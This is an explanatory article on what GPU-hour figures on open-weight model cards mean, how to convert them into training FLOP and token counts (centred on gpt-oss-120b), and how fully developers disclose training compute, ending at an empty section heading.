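# Training Compute of Open-Weight Models as Reported on Model Cards

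## What a GPU-hour figure on a model card is

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models that anyone can download and run. The document that accompanies them, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reports that the training run for gpt-oss-120b "required 2.1 million H100-hours to complete" and that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. An H100-hour is one hour of one H100, a processor that Nvidia sells for AI data centres. The general term is GPU-hour, after the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which most AI training runs.

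A GPU-hour figure measures machine time. For many models it is the most direct public clue to how much computation went into them, so readers use it to estimate what a model cost, how much electricity its training took, and how capable it is likely to be. People disagree about using it to estimate capability, and much of that disagreement stems from what the figure counts.

### Open weights and model cards

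A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that only some open-weight models are open source, a stricter label that also covers things such as the source code and training data. Outsiders who have the weights can count the parameters, work out the design and test the model as much as they like, but they can't learn from the weights how long training took, so they depend on what the developer chose to write down.

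Developers usually report GPU-hours on the model card, a document that describes how a model works, what it is for and how it did in tests. The *Annotated Model Card Template* from Hugging Face, a site where many developers post their weights, has fields for "Hardware Type" and "Hours used" under "Environmental Impact", beside fields for the cloud provider, the region and the carbon emitted. In that template, then, the hours are used to estimate electricity use and emissions, not capability.

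For gpt-oss, "model card" can refer to two documents. The download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, is a short card with parameter counts and instructions for running the model. It doesn't include GPU-hours, but it links to a longer card that does. From here on, "model card" includes the longer technical report wherever a developer publishes one.

A GPU-hour figure can be too poorly documented to use. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases of downloadable language models against a fixed list of criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for the compute used in the final training run. Some others reported GPU-hours but gave too little detail about the method or which stage of training the hours covered.

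### How a developer trains a model

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors slightly. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. OpenAI gives the amount of text used for gpt-oss only as "trillions of tokens".

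A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training is everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for successful attempts. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as "moderately compute-intensive", which may understate the compute used for some recent models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model whose reinforcement learning used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips over four weeks. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions a "high-compute RL stage" but doesn't give a figure.

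OpenAI put the figure of 2.1 million H100-hours under the heading "Pretraining" and wrote of "the training run" without saying whether that includes the later stages of training.

### The two gpt-oss models

In a conventional, "dense" network, every token passes through essentially all of the parameters. Both gpt-oss models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks four of them to process each token. Such a model has both a total parameter count, which covers everything it stores, and an active parameter count, which covers only what it uses to process one token. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, while the arithmetic per token, and with it much of the training time, depends on the active count.

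| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts each token uses per layer | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Reported training time | 2.1 million H100-hours | "almost 10x fewer" |

The larger model's 5.1 billion active parameters come from three parts. By OpenAI's breakdown, the expert blocks hold 114.71 billion parameters, but each token uses only four of the 128 experts, or about 3.58 billion. The attention blocks, which relate each token to the ones before it, add 0.96 billion, all of which every token uses. The table that turns the model's final state into a prediction adds roughly 0.58 billion. OpenAI leaves out a second table of about the same size, which turns incoming tokens into numbers. The same calculation gives 3.6 billion for gpt-oss-20b.

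Each expert has about 25 million parameters in both models, and each token uses four experts per layer. So apart from that final table, the difference in active parameters comes entirely from the larger model's twelve extra layers. Its total parameter count is much larger mostly because it has more experts to choose from.

gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but uses only about 1.4 times as many per token. Neither ratio is close to the almost tenfold gap in H100-hours, so the two training runs must differ in something besides model size, such as the number of tokens or how efficiently the chips ran.

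### Hours and operations

A GPU-hour figure is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are used. A hundred chips used for ten hours make 1,000 GPU-hours, as do ten chips used for a hundred hours. The figure normally includes time when chips are assigned to a job but idle.

Training compute, in the strict sense, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training, not the time the chips ran. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which is a speed. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved.

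A chip's top speed, or peak throughput, is the most operations per second it can perform, according to its maker. It depends on the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, and a chip that supports a shorter format can generally do more operations per second in it. *Neurograf v1* (2026), on a family of small Romanian-first language models, takes the peak of four H100s in BF16 as about 3.96 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so each chip's peak is just under 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second.

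Nvidia also quotes a peak twice as high, but it applies only to "sparse" arithmetic, in which two of every four numbers in a block are zero and the chip skips them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the lower, "dense" peak and explains that a mixture of experts does not qualify for the higher one, because leaving out some experts does not create that pattern of zeros in the experts that remain. Picking the wrong peak from a data sheet introduces a factor-of-two error.

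Real training runs fall well short of even the dense peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share they achieve is utilization, or in full model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) ÷ peak operations per second

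The numerator counts only the operations the model's design requires, so it excludes calculations the software repeats to save memory. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" on an engineer's dashboard, which can stay high when MFU drops because the chip is mostly moving data. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical MFU for large training runs. An MFU percentage should also be reported with the peak it is measured against. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* uses the 16-bit peak even for its 8-bit runs, for consistency, and states that the results are not utilization of the 8-bit peak.

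Suppose a developer trains a small model in BF16 on 100 H100s for 10 hours, at 40 per cent utilization.

- The run takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 H100-hours, or 3.6 million chip-seconds.
- At peak speed, 3.6 million chip-seconds would yield about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- At 40 per cent of peak, the run performs about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If the developer's software were worse and utilization were 20 per cent, a run of 1,000 H100-hours would give the model half as much training compute, but the model card would still report 1,000 H100-hours.

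*Neurograf v1* reports that pretraining its five models took 5,682 H100-hours and about 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP. At peak speed, the GPUs would have performed about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP in that time, so average utilization was roughly 45 per cent. That fits the utilization the paper reports for the individual models, which is around 50 per cent for the middle sizes and lower for the smallest and the largest.

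Other reports give only a total calculated from peak speed. *Piccolo* (2026) describes 647 training attempts on a 27-billion-parameter model, which took about 6,300 hours on chips made by Alibaba. It multiplies the hours by a reference peak speed to get 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and notes that the number of operations actually executed depends on the speed the chips achieved. At Epoch AI's typical utilization, the real total would be between 0.8 and 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The hours cover every attempt in the project's archive, whereas OpenAI's sentence is about a single run, so the two figures differ in scope as well as hardware.

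### Why readers want the number

The simplest use of a GPU-hour figure is to estimate cost. Multiplying the hours by a chip's hourly rental price gives a rough price for the computing. At an assumed two dollars an hour, the hypothetical run above would cost $2,000. This estimate excludes salaries, data and failed experiments.

GPU-hours can also be used to estimate energy use. Epoch AI starts with the chip's rated power (700 watts for an H100), then multiplies by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and, for 2025, by 1.08 to include cooling and other building overheads. The result is about 1.4 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour. This assumes full power, so a run whose chips are often idle will probably use less.

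A large figure is also evidence of the developer's resources, since only an organisation with a great deal of money or a generous supplier can use thousands of chips for months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists this link to resources as one advantage of using compute as a regulatory measure, because it singles out the developers with the most resources. The study adds that developers can estimate training compute before building a model, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it.

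Regulators, though, are interested in training compute mainly as an indicator of capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risks, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is in operations, so anyone comparing a model card's GPU-hours with it has to convert them first.

People disagree about how well a GPU-hour figure indicates a model's capability. Some think training compute is a good guide, because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Others think it is a guide only after adjustment for differences in how developers design and train their models. The most sceptical think the figure is now of little use, because too much of a current model's capability comes from things it doesn't measure. Which view is right depends largely on whether an hour on one chip is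 comparable with an hour on another, and on how much of a model's training the reported hours leave out.

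## What developers of open-weight models report

Developers who publish information about training compute report it in several forms, from a single total of GPU-hours to a breakdown by stage with a price. Readers can use GPU-hours to estimate rental cost and energy use, and can compare a count of operations directly with a legal threshold. Some developers give only token and parameter counts, from which readers can estimate the operations but not the hours.

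### Hours alone

OpenAI gives only a total for gpt-oss-120b, 2.1 million H100-hours. At two dollars an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, and at Epoch AI's rate of about 1.4 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, it would use about 2.9 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The run would have taken about 43 days on 2,048 H100s or about 11 days on 8,192, so its length can't be determined from the total alone. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, tabulates what developers have disclosed, and its row for gpt-oss has dashes for tokens, chips and cost. For Apertus-70B, the same table gives roughly 6 million H200-hours and 4,096 chips, or about two months if every chip ran throughout.

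A total can also cover only part of a model's training. For MiniMax-M1, the table lists hours only for reinforcement learning, at 258,048 H800-hours. That is exactly 512 chips times 21 full days, so the figure is evidently chips multiplied by calendar time, not metered hours. It is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 2.1 million hours, which OpenAI lists under pretraining.

A model can have separate totals for different chips. The developers of Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, an adaptation for Southeast Asian languages, used 12,800 H200-hours and 63,360 H100-hours. Adding these figures would assume that an hour on either chip provides the same amount of compute.

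### Hours with power draw and carbon

Meta's model cards for Llama 2 through Llama 4 report GPU hours, the chips' power draw, and estimated carbon emissions. Dividing the emissions by the energy used (hours times power) gives the carbon intensity that Meta assumed for its electricity. Outsiders can use this to check whether the emissions estimate is plausible for the training location.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's 2024 models, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, according to Data Phoenix's *The massive DeepSeek V3 rivals many of the latest openly available models*. At an H100's rated 700 watts, the chips alone would have used about 22 gigawatt-hours. With Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and the building, the estimate rises to about 42 gigawatt-hours.

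Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU hours to train, about eleven times the 2.8 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. Data Phoenix finds the gap striking because Llama is the smaller model, though it is smaller only in total parameters. Llama is dense and uses essentially all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Llama therefore uses about eleven times as many parameters per token, which matches the ratio of hours. This difference in design may explain much of the gap, but the chips and number formats also differed.

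Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists about 40 trillion pretraining tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. Dividing tokens by GPU-hours gives the training speed per chip, which helps check whether two GPU-hour totals cover similar kinds of work.

### Hours by stage, with a price

DeepSeek (2024) published one of the fullest accounts of the machine time used to train a large open-weight model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s, a version of Nvidia's data-centre chip made for the Chinese market under US export restrictions. "Context extension" in the table is a short training stage that teaches the model to handle longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

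| Stage of DeepSeek-V3 | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This account is valuable because its numbers can be checked against one another. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens and 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which gives 2.664 million H800-hours. On the company's 2,048 chips, that would take 54 days, consistent with its statement that pretraining took less than two months. Because all the inputs come from DeepSeek, the agreement rules out little more than an arithmetic error.

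DeepSeek assumes a price of $2 per GPU hour. At $3, the same training would cost $8.4 million. The company also notes that its reported total excludes earlier research and experiments.

A dollar figure is much harder to use without the GPU-hours it covers. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* covers a later disclosure about R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and describes training on 512 H800s for 80 hours. That is about 41,000 H800-hours, which would cost $82,000 at two dollars an hour. Either the $294,000 covers more work than the 80-hour run, or it is based on a price of about seven dollars per H800-hour.

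*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses the same layout to list H200-hours for each training stage of a model for Indian languages, totalling about 53,000. Fine-tuning on example answers takes 32 per cent of that, whereas all of post-training takes 0.2 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. One reason is that the Indic project began with continued pretraining of an existing model, and the list excludes the hours that went into the original model. The list also mixes two kinds of hours. For the long-context stage, the developers counted all the time they held the cluster, including startup and recovery from failures.

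In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) favor elapsed time over a single dollar figure because they consider it more representative of the resources a model needs. Their team at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had 1,024 H100s dedicated to the project. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished Olmo 3 Think 32B, including crashes, restarts and the evaluations between stages. They put the cost of those 56 days at $2.75 million.

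Elapsed time gives only a rough estimate of GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports 1.376 million H100-hours, which equals 56 days multiplied by 1,024 chips. But the first nine and a half days of pretraining used only 512 chips, so this figure overstates the run's use by about 117,000 hours. The guide also attributes the total to Olmo 3.1, a later version that Ettinger and colleagues made by continuing reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. That added about 113,000 hours, which the total excludes, so the two errors nearly cancel by coincidence.

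*Pythia* (2023), which covers eight research models, uses a narrower measure that excludes time lost between training steps. It calculates GPU-hours as seconds per step, times the number of steps, times the number of GPUs, divided by 3,600. Training all eight models once took 136,070 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The team trained every model on two versions of the data and then had to train both sets again, so the total for the paper was four times that, or 544,280 GPU-hours.

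### Operations, or only tokens and parameters

Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. That figure alone is not enough to estimate cost or energy use, which depend on the chips and how efficiently the software used them. Meta also reports GPU-hours. Dividing FLOP by GPU-hours gives the average speed per chip, which can be used to calculate utilization.

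Many developers state the model's size and the number of training tokens but not hours or FLOP. Reflection approximates the training compute of its Beam model as six operations per active parameter per token, a rule that also works for other models. DeepSeek (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, the estimate is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

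The estimate for V4-Pro is 3 per cent below the EU threshold, but the model could easily be above it. Rounding in the two inputs could account for most of the difference. The rule also leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which Reflection puts at about 2 per cent of operations in its own pretraining, and the estimate excludes post-training. DeepSeek could resolve the question by publishing a FLOP total and explaining how it was counted.

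### Disclosures from 2026

Kimi (2026), the launch post for Moonshot's Kimi K3, reports 2.8 trillion total parameters and a roughly 2.5-fold gain in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2. It doesn't report training hours, FLOP, tokens or an active parameter count, so readers can't estimate the model's training compute from the reported gain.

Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models trained on H200s and charts their training time in days. Post-training the largest took 13.3 days. Converting days to GPU-hours requires the number of chips used in each stage. Parallel reinforcement-learning runs complicate the conversion further, because the chart shows only the longest chain of them. The institute also publishes its training logs, so outsiders can see more detail than the chart gives.

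Reflection reports utilization for Beam, along with the peak speed and counting rules used to calculate it. It says pretraining reached 21 per cent in steady running and averaged 18 per cent with slow restarts included.

| Model | What the developer states | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active; 33 trillion tokens | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining |
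| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion parameters, 13 billion active; 32 trillion tokens | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion active parameters; 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens; H200 chips; days of training | About 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining |
| Kimi K3 (launch post) | 2.8 trillion parameters; 16 of 896 experts active | No estimate of training compute |
| Beam | About 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning; utilization | Up to 7.1 million GB300-hours for that stage |
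| Indic reasoning model | H200-hours for each stage | About 53,000 H200-hours after the original model's training |

The FLOP estimates all use the rule of six. They allow a rough comparison of the three models they cover, but they don't measure machine time. No such estimate is possible for Beam, though there is a good basis for the machine hours of one stage.

### An audit of 41 releases

Islam and Zaman's October 2026 audit shows that complete accounts are unusual. They took 24 criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a checklist that Stanford University researchers use to score AI developers, and applied them to what 17 model families disclose about pretraining. Of the 41 entries, 27 are open-weight and 14 come with enough code and data for outsiders to reproduce much of the work. ChatGPT made a first pass through the technical reports and other official documents.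 One author then checked every score against the sources, and the other checked them again. Because the second author was reviewing existing scores, they didn't calculate how often two independent coders would agree.

Four of the criteria concern compute. The last two columns show how many times, in 24 comparisons, a model gained or lost credit relative to the previous release in its family.

| Criterion | What it requires | Open-weight entries that met it (of 27) | Reproducible entries that met it (of 14) | Gains | Losses |
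|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | Total for the final training run, with the method of measurement | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | Elapsed time and hardware hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware | Number and type of chips | 9 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Provider | Who supplied the computing | 6 | 11 | 2 | 4 |

The two entries that met the compute-usage criterion are OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and Cerebras-GPT, from a company that makes its own AI chips. Across the four criteria there were ten losses and six gains, but eight of the losses concern hardware or provider. Hardly any release had credit for the amount of compute, so few could lose it.

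A model card that reports GPU-hours can still fail the compute-usage criterion. The index requires "appropriate units", usually FLOP, and a description of how the developer measured or estimated the total. It must also be clear which training the number covers; Islam and Zaman gave no credit when a statement combined stages without showing what belonged to pretraining. Llama 3.1 failed the requirement to describe the method, despite having both a FLOP budget and GPU-hours. OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss, which wasn't in the sample, would probably fail all three requirements.

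The scoring is strict, and a model can get a zero even when its developer has published related information. *Pythia* reports GPU-hours with an exact formula but gets no credit for either compute usage or duration, probably because it reports neither FLOP nor elapsed time. DeepSeek-V3 gets no credit for duration either, though its report gives H800-hours to four digits and says that pretraining took less than two months. The index requires elapsed time as a figure, such as "3 weeks", and an upper bound may not have been enough. DeepSeek-V3's report is far more useful for estimating compute than its score suggests.

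OLMo 3 is a similar case. It lost the credits OLMo 2 had for reporting compute usage and naming a provider, but gained one for hardware. Ettinger and colleagues describe the machine time almost day by day, but the compute-usage criterion requires total compute, and figures in days and dollars don't meet it.

DeepSeek's overall score fell from 6 out of 24 for its first three entries to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. The net decline came from lost credit on two criteria about data processing and one about whether the model derives from earlier ones. Its compute score started and ended at zero, though the company got credit for hardware with V3 and lost it with V3.2. Islam and Zaman warn that a lost credit doesn't show that a developer removed a document or deliberately withheld anything.

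### An audit of popular models

Islam and Zaman chose models that mostly had technical reports. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Hugging Face study, covers a much larger group and addresses an easier question, which make of chip each developer trained on. It started from the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026 and reports results for 3,876. It found no sign of the training chip for more than 40 per cent of these models, and signs of Nvidia hardware for another 1,581 (41 per cent). Closed models may be even less well documented, since Epoch AI's database has training hardware for only 38 per cent of the closed models it lists.

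These shares come from an automated classifier that searched each model's card and any linked paper or code repository. It accepted strong evidence of disclosure automatically and used a language model to judge weaker evidence. It counted any mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence, although a repository may mention CUDA only because users need it to run the model. It treated similar terms the same way, including OpenVINO, an Intel toolkit for running existing models. The classifier has therefore probably credited some developers with disclosures about training that they never made.

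The classifier can also miss real disclosures. Ríos and colleagues didn't track chips from Cerebras or SambaNova, so it has no category for Cerebras-GPT, one of only two entries to meet the compute-usage criterion in the other audit. They acknowledge that the models without a signal include some whose hardware they couldn't capture, but they give no error rate. The 40 per cent figure is best treated as rough. It also covers only the make of chip, and a developer can name Nvidia without reporting how many GPU-hours it used.

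### Why developers disclose or stay silent

Some developers publish compute figures because the figures are flattering. DeepSeek put V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of its report and wrote that it wanted to "emphasize again the economical training costs". In the abstract for V4, DeepSeek promotes a different saving, with V4-Pro needing 27 per cent as many operations per token as V3.2 on inputs of a million tokens. If other developers choose their headline numbers in the same way, published GPU-hours will tend to come from runs that used unusually little compute, and a reader who treats them as typical will underestimate how much compute such models take to train.

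Developers of fully open models say they disclose training details to support research. Ettinger and colleagues argue that researchers should be able to study every stage of a model's development, including its data and intermediate versions, and the Institute of Foundation Models cites transparency and reproducibility. These are reasons to report setbacks too, such as the days the Olmo team lost to unstable runs.

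Developers' reasons for omitting training details are harder to document. US export controls give Chinese developers a clear incentive to withhold chip types, more than training hours. The controls limit which processors they can buy, so a developer that names its hardware may reveal which restricted chips it has or how far it relies on domestic ones. Ríos and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Huawei's Ascend chips without saying so in its model cards or technical reports. According to TechSpot, the company first acknowledged owning Nvidia A100s in a supplementary document to its R1 paper in *Nature*. These reports don't establish why DeepSeek left the information out earlier.

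Developers may also omit training details at launch because they plan to publish them later. Kimi published benchmark scores and prices for K3 on the first day and promised details of its training in a later technical report.

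## Converting the gpt-oss figure into operations and tokens

A reader can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the machine time, or from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Only the first method is available for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI published the hours but not the token count. The reader can then use the estimated operations and the model's size to estimate the number of tokens. The result depends heavily on the number format and the utilization, and OpenAI published neither.

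### The two formulas

The hardware formula is

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak throughput × utilization

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds. The peak and the utilization must refer to the same number format.

The counting formula is the rule of six:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Many chips do both in a single step, but Epoch AI still counts two, to match the way chip makers usually report speed. In the backward pass, the software calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes four more operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition to find how the error depends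 on that parameter, and another of each to pass the error back to the previous layer.

"Training tokens" here means tokens processed. If a developer goes through the same text twice, every token in it counts twice.

The formula uses the active parameter count, as do *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). OpenAI's active count of 5.13 billion for gpt-oss-120b suits the formula well because it leaves out the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers. Epoch AI assigns that kind of table zero operations, since the software only looks up a row in it. Using the total of 116.8 billion parameters by mistake would give a token count about 23 times too low. The mistake would be hard to notice because the result would still fit OpenAI's "trillions of tokens".

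Six is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models on Hugging Face, allows the constant to range from 5 to 8 depending on the type of network, because the balance between attention and the other layers varies. The rule also leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which take up a larger share of the operations as passages get longer. By Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer, they would add about 12 per cent to gpt-oss-120b's operations on passages of 4,096 tokens, or about half that if the software skips comparisons with later tokens, which the model can't use. The increase is small partly because half of the model's layers look back only 128 tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the passage length it used in pretraining.

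Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilization. Developers also know their parameter and token counts exactly and can state them in one line.

Where developers publish enough for a comparison, their compute figures agree fairly well with the count from parameters and tokens. *Apertus* (2025) estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and the rule of six gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, about 7 per cent less. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. The paper applies the hardware formula to the model's A100-hours and measured utilization of 21 per cent, and gets 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pretraining. The rule of six, with 2.5 trillion tokens, gives 4.5 × 10²². Part of the gap comes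 from rounding the active parameters to 3 billion. The paper's architecture table implies about 3.2 billion, which raises the count to 4.9 × 10²².

### From 2.1 million hours to a token count

An H100's dense peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in BF16 and twice that in FP8. The calculation below for gpt-oss-120b assumes 40 per cent utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's typical range.

- The run took 2.1 million × 3,600 = 7.56 billion GPU-seconds.
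- At full speed, that would yield about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 or 1.5 × 10²⁵ in FP8.
- At 40 per cent, it yields about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 or 6.0 × 10²⁴ in FP8.
- Each token needs 6 × 5.13 billion = 30.8 billion operations.
- Dividing gives about 97 trillion tokens in BF16 or 194 trillion in FP8.

Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Number format | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied tokens |
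|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 15% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 36 trillion |
| BF16 | 21% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 51 trillion |
| BF16 | 30% | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 73 trillion |
| BF16 | 40% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 97 trillion |
| BF16 | 50% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 122 trillion |
| FP8 | 30% | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 146 trillion |
| FP8 | 40% | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 194 trillion |
| FP8 | 50% | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 243 trillion |

Within Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 per cent, then, the compute could be anywhere from 2.2 to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

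The two unknowns, precision and utilization, both affect the total through the number of operations each chip actually performed per second. A chip running at 20 per cent of its FP8 peak performs as many as one running at 40 per cent of its BF16 peak. Training in FP8 instead of BF16 therefore doubles the total only if the chips reach the same percentage of the higher peak.

Gaps like these are common. Epoch AI's worked example of the hardware formula uses iGPT-L, an earlier OpenAI image generator. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). Epoch AI had to assume 30 per cent utilization and a 16-bit format, the latter because a major company was training the model in 2020. It arrived at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

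The only clue to the number format used to pretrain gpt-oss comes from post-training. OpenAI post-trained the models with the expert weights in MXFP4, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter, so that the larger model would fit in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte chip. This choice was about storing and running the finished model, so pretraining could have used BF16, FP8 or a mixture.

Vladimir Nesov, an online commentator on AI, made much the same calculation in August 2025, shortly after the release. Assuming 40 per cent utilization, he got 188 trillion tokens in FP8 or 94 trillion in BF16. (His stated inputs give about 198 trillion for FP8, but the 5 per cent difference hardly matters here.) He thought FP8 was more likely for a model of this size. He set FP4 aside because an H100 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, and because he took OpenAI's remark about post-training as a sign that pretraining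 had used a higher precision. He therefore suggested that gpt-oss-120b might be the first open-weight model whose developer had implicitly revealed pretraining on 100 to 200 trillion tokens, though he allowed that some of the data may have been repeated. That many tokens would make the model heavily overtrained, meaning that it was trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size.

### Is the token estimate believable?

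A hundred trillion tokens would be a large training set. *ÜberWeb* lists token counts for a range of small open models, the highest being 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Nesov's lower figure is more than twice the Llama 4 Scout count.

But the same 2.1 million hours are consistent with an ordinary token count. At 15 per cent utilization in BF16, they imply about 36 trillion tokens, the number Qwen3 was trained on, and OpenAI's card doesn't rule this out.

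Fifteen per cent is half the low end of Epoch AI's typical range, so it would be a poor result for most large runs. It's less surprising for a mixture of experts, where each expert sees only a small share of the tokens and the chips spend more of their time moving data. Reflection's Beam averaged 18 per cent in pretraining, and Ciarfaglia and colleagues averaged 21 per cent. OpenAI may well have done better, since it is a much larger and more experienced developer than either, and its card mentions low-level chip code "expert-optimized" for these models.

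Guessing utilization can lead to a large error, as the Italian model illustrates. If Ciarfaglia and colleagues had published their 235,000 hours of pretraining but not their utilization or token count, a reader who assumed 40 per cent utilization would have inferred about 5.9 trillion tokens instead of the actual 2.5 trillion.

An estimate can use the throughput of another training run instead of separate guesses about format and utilization. DeepSeek-V3's parameters, tokens and hours imply about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H800-hour in pretraining. If OpenAI achieved the same rate per H100-hour, gpt-oss-120b took 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 84 trillion tokens. That is a big assumption, because the two models differ a good deal in size and design.

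The reported hours are consistent with either about 40 per cent utilization and an extraordinary amount of training text, probably with many repeats, or low utilization and less text. A published token count would show which is right. If the hours are mostly pretraining, it seems fairly safe to say the model processed more than ten trillion tokens, because a lower count would require BF16 utilization below about 4 per cent.

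### Six operations or eight

A reply to Nesov's estimate suggested that 8 may be a more accurate factor than 6, because developers usually save memory by recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Training software often discards most activations and recalculates them during the backward pass. In the extreme case, this means a complete second forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter and raises the factor from 6 to 8.

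With a factor of 8, the estimates at 40 per cent fall by a quarter, to 73 trillion tokens in BF16 or 146 trillion in FP8.

Whether that correction is right depends on what the 40 per cent measures. If it is MFU, which excludes recomputation, the factor should be 6. If it is the share of peak throughput the chips reached with recomputation included, the factor should be 8. A run that recomputes everything and reaches 40 per cent by the second measure has an MFU of 30 per cent. The table above gives 73 trillion tokens for that MFU in BF16, the same as the reply's method.

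Epoch AI's typical range is for utilization in published training runs, which developers mostly report as MFU, so 6 is the better choice for anyone who takes the 40 per cent from that range. The reply is still right that heavy recomputation is a reason to expect a lower MFU. The 5-to-8 range in *Hugging Carbon* reflects the type of network, not repeated work.

### Which training the hours cover

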